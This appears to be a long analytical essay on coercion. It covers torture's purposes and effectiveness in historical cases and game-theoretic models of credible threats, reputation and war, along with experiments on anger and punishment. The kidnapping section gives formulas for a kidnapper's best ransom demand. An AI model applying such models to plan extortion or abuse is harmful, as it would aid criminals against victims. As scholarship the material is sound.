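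French officers justified torture by describing a captured terrorist who knew where the next bomb would go off. In *Torture of terrorists?*, the historian Raphaëlle Branche (2007) argues that the army's real target was the FLN's political organisation rather than terrorism, which was not the nationalists' main form of action. The army wanted to destroy this organisation, which reached into villages and neighbourhoods all over Algeria, and thought ordinary civilians knew a good deal about it.

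### What each purpose predicts

The use of torture in Algiers was hardly unusual. Sullivan (2014) reports that in an average year between 1981 and 2010, about 80 per cent of states faced allegations of torture. A state may torture people to learn what they know, to frighten others, or to obtain confessions, and each purpose should produce a different pattern of torture.

| Purpose | Whom the state tortures | Who knows about it | When it stops | What it yields |
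|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The few who probably know something | As few people as possible | When the prisoner answers | Facts the torturer lacked |
| Intimidation | Many people, whatever they know | The people the state wants to frighten | When the torturer chooses | Fear |
| Confession | People the state already suspects | Few, though the confession may be public | When the prisoner says what the torturer expects | What the torturer already believed |

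Torture for information coerces the prisoner himself, while torture to intimidate punishes him as an example to others. When the aim is to intimidate, the prisoner's answers hardly matter, but the torturers still have to spare people who keep out of politics.

A government can deny torture to its courts and to foreigners while the people it rules hear of it through rumour, so official secrecy is weak evidence of whether the torture is meant to gain information or to intimidate. French law prohibited torture, and Branche found no document in the archives that explicitly justified it, but a French soldier whom Rejali quotes said that released prisoners told others until everyone knew.

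The number of victims can also be a poor guide to the purpose of torture, since an army trying to map a whole organisation might torture thousands of people for a little information from each. The torture in Algiers fits that aim better than the search for a bomb. But Rejali also reports that soldiers went on hurting prisoners long after they could have learned anything useful, which looks more like intimidation or sadism.

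### The prisoner who has nothing to tell

Unlike a besieged town, which can always surrender, a prisoner who knows nothing can't comply with a demand for information. The interrogator may not be able to tell him from a prisoner who is keeping a secret.

Suppose an interrogator holds 100 prisoners, 20 of whom each know where a different weapon is hidden. Under torture, ten of the 20 give the right address and ten say nothing. Of the 80 who know nothing, 40 invent an address to stop the pain and 40 insist that they have nothing to tell. The interrogator now has 50 addresses, ten of them right, and 50 prisoners who gave no address, ten of whom know one. In each group, one prisoner in five knows where a weapon is hidden, the same proportion as before the torture, so the interrogator learns nothing from whether a prisoner gave an address.

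If the torturer checked every address, he would find ten weapons. That would leave 90 prisoners who had told him nothing true, and only ten of them would have anything true to tell. If he went on, he would be torturing eight people who knew nothing for each one who had a secret.

Wantchekon and Healy (1999), in *The "Game" of Torture*, add uncertainty about the character of the torturer and the prisoner. A torturer with scruples may still begin, to test whether the prisoner can resist, and a weak prisoner may hold out for a while to find out whether the torturer has scruples. Once a state has approved torture for information, therefore, some torture is likely even when neither man is as hard as the other fears. They conclude that the only effective remedy is a culture in which prisoners resist.

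The political scientist John Schiemann also models interrogation as a game in which the players lack information about each other. In a letter printed in Good Authority's *torture and social science revisited*, he explains that he built a model because good data on torture don't exist and won't. He concludes that torture kept within the limits its supporters propose would not produce the results they promise. *Torture Is Not a Game* objects to the whole method because treating torture as a contest between two players hides what it is and invites officials to use such models to improve it. That is a reason to be careful about publishing such work, but Schiemann's conclusions give officials little reason to use torture.

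### Promises an interrogator can't keep

*The economics of torture (updated)* (2009) summarises an argument by the economist Roger Koppl, who named two conditions for torture to yield reliable information. The interrogator must recognise the truth when he hears it, and the prisoner must believe that the interrogator will then stop. In *Torture and the Commitment Problem*, Baliga and Ely (2016) assume that the interrogator can check every answer, which meets the first condition, but find that torture still loses most of its value.

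An informed prisoner will talk only if silence is sufficiently more likely than talking to bring more pain. But talking shows that he is worth questioning, which gives the interrogator good reason to demand more. If he stays silent, the interrogator begins to think the prisoner knows nothing and moves on to someone else. So the interrogator can't credibly promise to stop after an answer or threaten to continue after a long silence. An al-Qaeda manual that Baliga and Ely quote warned members that giving up a little information would only bring more torture.

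Suppose that each session of torture is a loss of 1 for the prisoner (H) and 1 for the interrogator (K), whose loss includes his time and any scruples or fear of prosecution. The interrogator thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the prisoner is informed. An informed prisoner has 50 secrets, and each one he gives up is a loss of 1 for him and a gain of 1 for the interrogator. If the interrogator could commit himself to 50 sessions for silence and none for a full answer, an informed prisoner would tell him everything. The interrogator would gain 50 four times out of five and lose 50 on useless sessions the fifth time, an average gain of 30.

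Without that commitment, he has to decide before every session whether to hold it. He will hold one last session only if the prisoner is at least 50 per cent likely to be informed, since he gains 1 if the prisoner talks and loses 1 if the prisoner has nothing to tell. To threaten two sessions, he must start out at least 67 per cent sure that the prisoner is informed. The first session is worth holding only if there is at least a one in three chance that the prisoner will talk in it, and if the prisoner doesn't talk, the chance that he is informed falls from 67 to 50 per cent. Baliga and Ely's formulas give the following limits for these values.

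| Sessions he can credibly threaten | How sure he must be at the start | Most secrets the prisoner will give up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 67% | 2 |
| 4 | 80% | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 9 |

At 80 per cent, the interrogator can threaten at most four sessions, so the prisoner will give up at most four of his 50 secrets. The interrogator's average gain is at most 0.8, compared with 30 if he could commit himself in advance.

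Shorter sessions make matters worse for the interrogator, because he can still threaten only the same number of them and each one hurts less. Harsher methods can also backfire, since a prisoner who might have talked under mild pressure expects harsher treatment once he does. The interrogator could hand the prisoner over to someone who enjoys torture and would continue through any silence, but that person would have no reason to stop after an answer. Paying for information in small sums avoids both problems, since the interrogator gets something each time he pays.

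The limit depends on K. An interrogator who loses almost nothing by continuing can threaten many more sessions, so torture should yield more for an institution with plenty of time and few scruples.

### The Inquisition's records

The Spanish Inquisition hunted people who secretly practised Judaism, Islam or Protestantism, and could imprison suspects for years. Hassner (2020), in *The Cost of Torture*, studied its archives because reliable evidence on modern torture is scarce. His main source was a manuscript of 1,046 cases heard by the Toledo tribunal between 1575 and 1610. According to *The Spanish Inquisition and the Effectiveness of Torture* (2020), a blogger's summary of Hassner's article, the inquisitors tortured 123 of these suspects, about 12 per cent. Of those tortured, 29 per cent confessed, and each confession matched the existing evidence closely enough for the court to convict.

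Inquisitors usually just ordered suspects to tell the truth, because they knew that leading questions produce the answers an interrogator wants. Hassner found that people who talked under torture gave accounts of names, places and religious practices that matched those of witnesses who had not been tortured.

The inquisitors used torture late in their investigations, mainly to check what they had already heard. Hassner (2022) describes their investigation of twelve members of a secret Jewish community in Mexico, most of whom had cooperated before the court tortured anyone. Violante Rodríguez refused to name others for the first nine months of her imprisonment. Under torture she incriminated five people, including her daughter. But other witnesses had already given the court every name it heard from members of this group under torture.

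Hassner concludes that torture can extract true information, though slowly and in fragments. His evidence supports the view that torture serves to gain information, but only to confirm suspicions. The torture he studied also partly resembles torture for confessions, in which prisoners would be expected to repeat what the court believed. The open questions and matching details make such repetition less likely but don't rule it out. We also can't tell from the records how many of the 71 per cent who didn't confess had anything to hide. The historian Francois Soyer (2017) thinks the history of the Inquisition in Spain and Portugal offers far more evidence that torture is counterproductive. Hassner advises extreme caution in applying his findings to modern interrogators, who rarely have years to wait.

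### The CIA programme

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001, the CIA secretly held at least 119 people abroad and used what it called "enhanced interrogation techniques" on 39 of them. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) is the fullest account. Senator Dianne Feinstein (2014), who chaired the committee, told the Senate that the published text summarized a classified report of 6,700 pages with 38,000 footnotes. The committee spent more than five years reviewing some 6.3 million pages.

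Its first finding was that the techniques were not an effective way to obtain accurate information or cooperation. RFE/RL reports that investigators examined 20 prominent cases that the CIA had presented as successes. In some, they found no connection between the interrogations and the success. In the others, the CIA had already learned the crucial facts elsewhere, or the prisoner had revealed them before the harsh treatment began.

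The CIA replied that its interrogations had produced intelligence that helped to stop attacks and save lives. But its director, John Brennan, said nobody could know whether the harsh techniques had made prisoners give useful information. Republican senators on the committee took no part in the study, and KEYT reports that six of the seven signed a dissent saying the programme had undoubtedly saved lives. They also quoted Brennan's earlier complaint that the study was a "prosecutor's brief", according to MPR News' *Report says CIA misled Senate, White House on interrogation program* (2014). The committee did not interview the CIA officers involved, which is a real weakness, but it relied on the agency's own records, which did not support the CIA's claims about its best cases.

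Individual cases have convinced almost nobody. Sullivan compares two that each side often cites. An FBI interrogator said that Abu Zubaydah, a captured al-Qaeda member, identified the planner of the 2001 attacks, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, during ordinary questioning and stopped talking once the CIA began to torture him. The *Washington Post* reported that Mohammed refused to cooperate until the CIA tortured him, and then talked at length. According to other reports, the CIA had gone back to building rapport by the time he talked.

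Torture also produced a false story that some American officials wanted to hear. Baliga and Ely cite Lawrence Wilkerson, a former State Department chief of staff, who said that evidence of a link between al-Qaeda and the Iraqi ruler Saddam Hussein came from torturing a suspect called al-Libi. There was no such link, and al-Libi had made it up to stop the pain.

*Toward a Science of Torture?* argues that science can't settle whether torture works, because a proper comparison with other methods would be impossible and unethical. *Torturing Without a Parachute* replies that other kinds of evidence have already seriously damaged the CIA's claims. Both can be right, since researchers can show that particular successes did not come from torture without knowing what it might achieve elsewhere.

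The CIA's programme was secret and held few prisoners, which is consistent with a search for information, but its choice of prisoners fits that purpose less well. Hassner argues that the CIA tortured terrorist leaders because of what they had done, with too little regard for what they were likely to be hiding, which points to anger. *Who Tortures the Terrorists?* (Conrad, Conrad and colleagues, 2014) finds that armed forces torture more widely when their country faces terrorism, especially in democracies, but either anger or an urgent need for information would produce that result.

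### Confessions in Saddam Hussein's Iraq

Einolf (2022), in *How Torture Fails*, examined the testimony of 57 people tortured under Saddam Hussein. Most said they had confessed nothing and given no information. They knew the government relied on confessions to convict people, and that talking would bring more torture. Some real opponents of the government gave accurate information at first and false information when the torture continued. Innocent people made up confessions.

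The sample probably exaggerates how many people resisted. Prisoners who confessed were more likely to be convicted, and perhaps executed, so they were less likely to survive to testify. Survivors may also be ashamed to admit betraying someone. But those who kept silent said they did not expect an answer to end the pain, which is the reason in Baliga and Ely's model. Iraq is the clearest example here of the third purpose, because the government depended on confessions in court and got false ones from innocent people.

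### Latin America's military governments

When soldiers seized power in Chile in September 1973, they rounded up trade unionists, local officials and other supporters of the government they had overthrown. In 2004 an official commission recognised more than 27,000 people as former political prisoners, about 94 per cent of whom reported torture. Roughly two thirds of the arrests took place before the end of 1973. Most of these prisoners had belonged to legal organisations and had few secrets to give up, so torture on this scale is consistent with an aim to intimidate. From 1974 Chile's new secret police concentrated on underground left-wing parties and tried to get their members' names and addresses, which looks more like a search for information.

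Argentina's military rulers, who took power in 1976, ran about 340 secret detention centres. A national commission later documented 8,960 disappearances. Guerrilla groups told their members to hold out for a day or two so that comrades could move, and interrogators hurried to get answers before then. Yet the victims also included students and union members who had no part in the fighting, and the authorities killed many prisoners whether or not they had talked. The government denied holding the prisoners, but their families knew they had vanished, and some survivors returned and described what had happened.

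Wantchekon and Healy's model predicts this mixture. In the model, when a state tortures to intimidate its opponents, even torturers with scruples behave like sadists, and torture becomes more widespread and more cruel. A security service that starts torturing to find guerrillas' addresses may therefore torture more people, and more cruelly, if its superiors also want to frighten the opposition.

Guatemala's army fought left-wing guerrillas until 1996. A truth commission later found that the guerrillas had never been strong enough to be an immediate threat to the state, and that the army knew this. Most people the army secretly detained and interrogated disappeared or were executed, so a prisoner had little reason to think that answering would save him.

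*The (in)effectiveness of torture for combating insurgency* (Sullivan, 2014) uses this war to test whether torture reduces later violence. Sullivan collected monthly figures for each municipality between 1977 and 1994 from thousands of interviews and 22 press and human-rights sources. He then matched places where the army had tortured people with similar places where it had not, and compared how the number of killings changed. After torture, killings by the army and its allies rose significantly, while killings by guerrillas showed no consistent change.

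These results can't establish why the army tortured people. Its own killings may have increased because prisoners gave up names, true or false, and the army then killed those people. Or the army may have moved into a district and begun to torture and kill there at about the same time, which matching can't fully rule out. Either way, torture did not measurably reduce guerrilla killings in the short term, either by giving the army information or by frightening its enemies. Sullivan suggests that the guerrillas changed their organisation and tactics in response, or used anger at the torture to win support.

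## Why rational threateners sometimes carry out their threats

The Guatemalan army may have tortured people out of anger, habit or bad judgement. It is harder to explain why a rational person would ever have to carry out a threat.

Suppose a commander and a town both know everything that matters. A sack would do the town 100 units of harm, and it would certainly follow a refusal and never follow a surrender. If meeting the commander's demand would do the town 30 units of harm, the town gives in. If meeting it would do 120, he can see that the town would refuse and that he would then have to carry out a sack that leaves him worse off, so he doesn't make the threat. The town isn't sacked in either case, just as Nash's bargainers hold terrible threats and never use them.

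People sometimes carry out threats even when neither side has made a mistake. The overseer described earlier, for example, can't see how hard people work and so punishes some who did what he wanted. There are several other such cases, and a remedy that prevents harm in one can cause it in another.

### Selten's chain store

A conqueror with many cities to take may destroy one that resists as a warning to the others. In 1978 the economist Reinhard Selten found a flaw in the reasoning behind this strategy. He imagined a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In one town after another, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts them both.

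Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, explain how a chain store's threat of a price war against its rivals unravels. The argument is the same if the chain store is a conqueror and the rivals are cities. When he reaches the last city, he has nobody left to impress, so he will spare it even if it resists, and it therefore resists. Since the last city will resist whatever he does, he has no reason to destroy the second-to-last city either, so it resists too. The same reasoning works back to the first city, so they all resist and he spares them all.

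Selten called this a paradox because he could find no flaw in the logic, yet it seemed sensible for the chain to fight its early rivals. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, trace the result to common knowledge. Every city knows that the conqueror dislikes destroying cities, every city knows that the others know it, and so on without end, so even a city that had watched him destroy ten others would still expect him to spare it.

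The argument also depends on there being a last city. Milgrom and Roberts show that if there were always more cities to conquer, the threat could be credible even with common knowledge. But the theory would equally allow the conqueror never to destroy a city and every city to resist, along with many patterns in between, so it would predict very little.

### A doubt of 1 per cent

Both papers repair the argument by making the cities slightly unsure about the conqueror. In Kreps and Wilson's version, he may enjoy destruction.

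Suppose a conqueror will come to 30 cities one at a time, and each will resist unless it thinks he is at least 50 per cent likely to destroy it for resisting. At the start, they all think there is a 1 per cent chance that he enjoys destroying cities that resist. In fact he is an ordinary conqueror who would rather not destroy cities, though he gains more from a city's surrender than he loses by destroying one.

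An ordinary conqueror would not destroy the last city for resisting, so that city yields only if it is at least 50 per cent sure that he enjoys destruction. When two cities are left, he has some reason to pretend that he does, because destroying the first would make the last more suspicious. He destroys the first just often enough to leave the last undecided about yielding, and a suspicion of 25 per cent is then enough to make the first yield. The suspicion needed halves with each additional city left. It is 1.6 per cent with six cities left and 0.8 per cent with seven, and the cities' actual suspicion lies between these figures.

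| Cities left, including this one | Chance that he would destroy it for resisting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 30 | 100% | yields |
| 7 | 64% | yields |
| 6 | 32% | resists |

The first 24 cities yield, and only the last six may resist. While at least eight are left, he would certainly destroy a city that resisted, because sparing it would show that he was an ordinary conqueror and all the later cities would resist. When six are left, the next city does resist. If he spares it, he reveals that he is an ordinary conqueror and spares the other five as well. If he destroys it, the suspicion that he is not an ordinary conqueror rises from 1 to about 3 per cent, and the next city is indifferent between yielding and resisting. If a surrendered city is worth twice what he loses by destroying one, he destroys an average of about half a city over the whole campaign. Even a suspicion of one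 in a thousand would make every city yield while more than ten remained.

A threat can work even when the threatened city knows that the conqueror would rather spare it. Milgrom and Roberts describe a case with two cities, in which the first knows this and the conqueror knows that it does. Suppose he would lose 0.2 by destroying the first city and gain 1 from a surrender. He thinks there is an even chance that the second city is less well informed and would surrender if he destroyed the first, because it would take him for a habitual destroyer. Destroying the first city would therefore bring him 0.5 on average for a loss of 0.2, so he would do it if that city resisted. The first city can work this out, so it surrenders.

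Foresight makes a conqueror more dangerous here, because it makes him willing to destroy a city he would spare if he thought only about that city. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more to someone who can use it more often or who gives more weight to the future. The truth about an ordinary conqueror would end both the destruction and the surrenders, but only if every city learned it and knew that the others had. If he could visibly bind himself to destroy any city that resisted, he would not need to build a reputation. All 30 cities would yield and none would be destroyed, though they would all lose their independence.

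### Massacres that came early

In this example, the danger comes at the end of the campaign, but real massacres often came near the beginning. Drogheda was the first town Cromwell besieged in Ireland. At Clonmel, his last siege there, he gave the town terms. That fits the model better, although his successor still had towns to take and could have used the reputation.

Milgrom and Roberts explain why violence comes early. In their version, cities differ in how much they would lose by resisting, and they think the conqueror might be someone who never destroys anything. That possibility encourages a city with little to lose to test him early. If he destroys it, later cities know he is not that kind of conqueror, and only the toughest resist, so he seldom has to carry out the threat. Suppose that even the boldest city resists only if it thinks the chance of destruction is below 25 per cent, and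 that the cities initially see about a one in a million chance that he always destroys those that resist. By the paper's formula, at most nine cities would ever resist a conqueror who destroyed every city that did, however many he visited.

Kreps and Wilson also mention that the conqueror may not know whether the cities are stubborn enough to resist even certain destruction. If he spared the first one that resisted, ordinary cities could gain by pretending to be stubborn. He may therefore destroy the first few to deter the rest from pretending.

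The violence can last longer when the same two sides meet repeatedly and each has a reputation to protect. Each keeps fighting in the hope that the other is about to give in, although both will almost certainly lose by it in the short run. Kreps and Wilson compare this to a game of chicken. It is more likely to occur between an occupying army and a resistance movement than between a conqueror and a city he attacks once.

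These explanations are plausible, but it is easy to find one for almost any pattern. Kreps and Wilson suspect that a theorist could get any result he wanted from such a model by choosing the right small doubt, and they admit that game theory gives him no basis for choosing it. Early massacres are therefore only weak evidence that the threatener was building a reputation. We would also need to know what the cities believed before the first one fell.

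### Demands that some targets will refuse

A conqueror may also not know how much a city would mind the threatened harm. Suppose he can bind himself to carry out his threat and everybody knows it. The city's aversion to the harm (H) is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and carrying out the threat costs him 10 (K). The city pays if he demands less than H and refuses if he demands more.

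| Demand | Share of targets that refuse | Average payment | Average cost of punishing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 16 | 2 | 14 |
| 45 | 45% | 24.75 | 4.5 | 20.25 |
| 70 | 70% | 21 | 7 | 14 |

His best demand is 45. He could hurt fewer people by demanding less, but he would lose more in payments than he saved on punishment. So he plans from the start to hurt 45 per cent of his targets. Nobody makes a mistake, since the targets who refuse would rather suffer the harm than pay.

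If he loses more by carrying out the threat, he carries it out less often. With K at 50, his best demand is 25 and only a quarter of targets refuse. But a more terrible threat doesn't reduce refusals. If aversion ranges from 0 to 200 and K is back at 10, he raises his demand to 95. Slightly more targets refuse than under the original threat, and they suffer twice as much.

If the threatener knew how much each target would pay to avoid the harm, he would demand slightly less than that and hurt nobody. But the targets would be worse off, losing 50 on average, compared with about 35 when he has to guess. They therefore have good reason to hide how frightened they are, even though some of them will be hurt as a result.

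Better means of commitment increase the harm in this example. When a target refuses to pay 45, the threatener learns that its aversion is below 45, and he would rather make a smaller demand than spend 10 on punishing it. But if targets expect a second offer, more of them will refuse the first, so he gets his 20.25 only by binding himself to punish instead of bargaining. If he couldn't bind himself at all and had no reputation to protect, no one would believe the threat and no one would suffer. Better reasoning could increase or reduce the harm. A timid threatener who learned to calculate would raise his demand from 20 to 45 and hurt more people, while a greedy one would lower his from 70 to 45 and hurt fewer.

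Sechser, in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, uses a similar model in which a refusal leads to a war that either side may win. He finds that stronger states make larger demands, so their threats may fail at least as often as those of weaker states. Pauly explains powerful states' poor record differently. Sechser also finds that threats are more likely to succeed against resolute targets, because the threatener asks for less. Likewise, if aversion in the example above ranges only from 0 to 50, the best demand falls to 20, and 40 per cent refuse instead of 45.

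Sechser's main case is the Soviet Union's dispute with Finland in 1939. Stalin wanted a naval base, islands in the Gulf of Finland and a new border farther from Leningrad, so that Germany could not attack the city through Finland. He thought he could easily beat the Finns but preferred not to fight them. His negotiators tried to find out how much the Finns would give up, at one stage by pointing to a map and asking about one island after another. The Finns realized this and refused to cooperate. Stalin hardly reduced his demands, and at the end of November he invaded. Finland lost more land than he had first demanded, but perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers died. Sechser thinks both sides pushed too far in the negotiations. Stalin took a gamble, but he also miscalculated, because he was badly wrong about the Finnish army.

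A threatener may prefer to know less about his target. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a well-meaning attacker who knew that an enemy leader had little to gain from defiance would put pressure on the leader alone, which would spare some civilians. But people would then learn something from his choice of method. If he hurt the whole population, they would have more reason to think him hostile, which discourages a revolt, but also more reason to think that their leader was holding out for selfish reasons, which encourages one. The second effect must be stronger, or he wouldn't use this method. Even so, averaged over all the leaders he might face, he does worse than if he knew nothing about them.

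### Promises that nobody can enforce

War raises the same puzzle, even though most of the suffering in wars comes from fighting over something rather than from punishing people who refused a demand. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, shows that under very broad conditions some settlement exists that two rational states would both prefer to a costly fight. Suppose they dispute land worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and the war would cost each of them 10. Fighting is then worth 40 to each, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 40.

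Fearon finds essentially two reasons why rational leaders might miss such a bargain. They may have private information about their strength and resolve and a reason to lie about it, like the targets who hide their fear. Or they may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain that both would prefer.

This second problem can cause a war even when both sides know everything. Suppose one state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today. Its rival is building up its army, and by next year the first state's chance will have fallen to 40 per cent. War still costs each side 10, so fighting today is worth 60 to the first state and 20 to its rival. Both would be better off if the rival let the first state keep 65 for good. But next year war will be worth 50 to the rival, so it will no longer accept 35. The first state attacks now because it foresees this.

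Some of the Mongols' behaviour looks like a response to the same problem. At Balkh, by Juvaini's account, the Mongols didn't trust a promise to submit. Tirmiz had the opposite worry, since a town that pulled down its walls could not have resisted further Mongol demands. Finland could have worried about further demands too. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania accepted Soviet bases in the autumn of 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed all three the following summer.

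Some disputes are over things that are hard to divide, such as a throne or a holy city. Fearon gives this less weight as a cause of war, and Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. Suppose that two claimants to a throne worth 100 would each win a war half the time, at a cost of 10 each. A war would be worth 40 to each of them on average, while tossing a coin for the throne would be worth 50. But the loser of the toss would have nothing, and he could still get an average of 40 by fighting. The claimants could share the chance of getting the throne without a war if the loser could be trusted to accept the result.

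Better means of commitment would help prevent these wars, for example an outside power strong enough to punish whoever broke the agreement. Commitment led to more suffering in the previous example because it bound the threatener to a threat, but here it would bind the rival to a promise. Better information would not help, since both sides already know the figures. Better reasoning could make war more likely, because a state that didn't look beyond this year would accept the 65 and stay at peace.

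### Two commitments at once

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by making it impossible for himself to give way. If both sides do this at the same time, they may be stuck, as when two bargainers send each other binding letters that cross in the post.

The economist Vincent Crawford found in 1982 that the two sides can fail to agree even when their commitments are not very firm. In his model, each side can try to commit itself to a demand, but only it knows how much it would lose by backing down. As Dutta (2011) summarises the result in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, there is always some chance of disagreement if large losses from backing down are unlikely.

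A simpler example suggests why. Two sides have 10 to divide, and each can try to bind itself to a demand for 8, which works only 10 per cent of the time. If one side is bound, the other has to take the remaining 2. If neither is, they get 5 each. If both are bound, they carry out their threats and each loses 5. When both try, a side that succeeds in binding itself gets 8 instead of 5 nine times out of ten, because the other is usually free to give way. The rest of the time, it loses 5 instead of getting 2. The attempt is therefore worth making whatever the other side does, so both try, and 1 per cent of the time both are bound and carry out their threats.

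Suppose instead that every attempt works. If one side expects the other to bind itself, it should hold back and take the 2, so nobody gets hurt when both know which side will act first. But if the two sides are alike and neither knows what the other will do, each binds itself 30 per cent of the time in the balanced solution, and the chance of disaster rises ninefold to 9 per cent. Better means of commitment can therefore either remove the danger or increase it.

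Both sides in this example reason perfectly, so better reasoning alone can't save them. Timely information can help, because either side would give way if it could see that the other was already bound. But each would then have a reason to bind itself first, and in the rush they might still act too close together for either to notice in time.

Someone who wants to apply pressure safely can leave the other side a way to retreat. Slantchev illustrates this with the Cuban missile crisis. If American aircraft had bombed the missile sites, the Soviet government would have had to choose between fighting back and a humiliating defeat. President Kennedy instead ordered a blockade, which left the next dangerous step to the Soviet government, whose ships could still turn round. If the Soviet government had already made it impossible to recall the ships, the blockade would have led straight to a fight.

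## Anger and revenge as a source of credible threats

A threatener who can't commit himself to carrying out a threat and has no reputation to protect may still frighten people if they think he might lose his temper. *A simple game model of kidnapping* (Selten, 1976) applies this idea to a kidnapper who demands a ransom. Killing the hostage would bring him no money and could only make his punishment worse, so a calm kidnapper would release the hostage even if the family refused to pay. But a low offer might make him angry enough to kill the hostage anyway.

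*Kidnapping model* (Iqbal, Masson and Abbott, 2017) sets out Selten's formula for the risk that a kidnapper kills his hostage in anger. If he demands D and the family offers C, the risk is a(1 − C/D), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures his temper. The risk falls from a when the family offers nothing to zero when it meets the demand.

In this example, a kidnapper has an a of 0.25, and the hostage's death would be as bad for the family as losing $1,000,000. The example leaves out the police for now.

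| Demand | Family's best offer | Chance of an angry killing |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 0 |
| $200,000 | $200,000 | 0 |
| $250,000 | $125,000 | 12.5% |
| $350,000 | 0 | 25% |

If he demands $200,000, holding back $1,000 adds 0.125 per cent to the risk of death. That is about as bad for the family as losing the $1,000, so the family pays in full. If he demands more, the family does better to haggle and accept some risk. He therefore asks for $200,000, the family pays, and he has no reason to get angry.

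In general, the kidnapper's best demand is [a/(1 + a)] × W/(1 − r), where W is the family's loss if the hostage dies and r is the chance that the police catch him. A kidnapper with no temper gets nothing. If escape is certain, a kidnapper with an a of 0.5 gets a third of W, and the most furious gets half. Better policing raises the ransom, because the family expects to get its money back if the police catch him, but it also makes kidnapping less profitable. If capture would be as bad for the kidnapper in the table as losing $1,000,000, he should give up the plan once r exceeds 20 per cent.

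Selten assumed that the police were equally likely to catch a kidnapper whether or not he killed the hostage. Iqbal and colleagues point out that a kidnapper who is more likely to be caught after releasing the hostage, perhaps because the hostage could identify him, may prefer to kill even after the family has paid. That would raise q, the chance of harm after compliance, and give the family less reason to pay.

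### Why natural selection might favour a temper

The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that emotions such as anger can make threats credible, and Robert Frank developed the argument in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Frank imagined a man with a $200 briefcase that a thief would like to steal. To get it back, the man would have to spend a day in court and lose $300 in pay. If the thief thinks the man cares only about money, he will take the briefcase. If he knows the man would prosecute out of anger, he will leave it alone. The man loses money whenever he takes revenge, but few people steal from him, so natural selection could favour his temper.

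Anger suits coercion better than sadism because anger usually needs a provocation, which people can avoid giving. Collins explains in *Emotions* that guilt can support promises in a similar way, because people can trust someone who would feel bad about cheating them.

The argument works only if thieves can recognise a temper. A calm man loses $200 in each theft and an angry one loses $300, so if thieves can't tell them apart, the angry man is worse off. He comes out ahead only if his temper deters more than a third of the thieves who would otherwise rob him.

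The temper must also be hard to fake. A calm man who could look furious would do better than a man with a real temper or one who looked calm, since thieves would avoid him and he would lose only $200 if one stole from him anyway. If many people learned to do this, thieves would stop taking angry looks seriously, and a real temper would no longer deter them. Frank thought that involuntary signs, such as movements of facial muscles that few people can control, made faking difficult.

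President Nixon tried to make his threats credible by faking anger. Collins quotes his "Madman Theory", that the North Vietnamese should believe he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert, hoping that the Soviet government would notice and put pressure on its ally, but this did not visibly help him.

*The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) traces the theory from game theory to psychological experiments. In one experiment, which Reed and DeScioli published with Steven Pinker in 2014, people decided how much money to offer a stranger after watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. The angry face brought higher offers when the stranger demanded 70 per cent of the money, but not when he demanded half, which people already expected him to insist on. Since the researchers supplied the clips, the result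 suggests that displays of anger can work even when the anger is not real.

### What people will pay to punish

Economists have studied costly revenge with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, which leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people typically reject offers below a fifth of the total about half the time. Most proposers offer 40 or 50 per cent, partly because they expect such rejections.

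The threat to reject a low offer weakens when rejection means giving up more money. In 2011 Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported on ultimatum games in villages in north-east India, where they arranged for proposers to make low offers. Hardly anyone rejected these offers when the sum being divided was worth about 1,600 hours' pay.

In a 2002 study of punishment in groups, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter divided 240 students into groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money per round and could contribute to a joint project. Every unit contributed returned 0.4 units to each member, so a group earned most if everyone gave everything, but each member earned most by giving nothing. In some rounds, players could then pay one unit to take three away from another player.

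About 84 per cent of the students punished somebody at least once, and most of the punishment fell on those who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over time when students could punish and fell when they couldn't. As Elster (2005) points out, no two students met more than once, so nobody could use punishment to build a reputation.

Fehr and Gächter thought anger drove the punishment. According to *Evidence of an Alternative Currency for Altruism in Laboratory-Based Experiments*, their evidence was that people felt angry with cheats in imaginary versions of the game. Later experiments measured anger more directly. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* (2018) finds that players who felt angrier spent more on punishment, and that habitual free riders were about as angry as everyone else when others gave less than they did. *Communicating emotions, but not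 expressing them privately, reduces moral punishment* (2023) cites experiments in which making people angry led them to punish more.

In *Unobserved punishment supports cooperation*, an experiment by Drew Fudenberg and Parag Pathak, players learned only at the end how much others had punished them. Being punished therefore couldn't change how anyone played during the game, but players still punished each other. They also kept contributing, apparently because they expected others to punish free riders. Similarly, in Selten's model, the family pays because it fears the kidnapper's anger without having seen it.

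### Revenge against people who cooperate

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping the same groups together for ten rounds. In some cities, players punished others equally harshly whether those others had given less than the punisher or at least as much. The table compares average contributions, out of 20, in five of the cities.

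| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Players in Muscat and Athens were among the harshest towards people who cooperated. The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that students in Boston earned more than two and a half times as much as those in Muscat.

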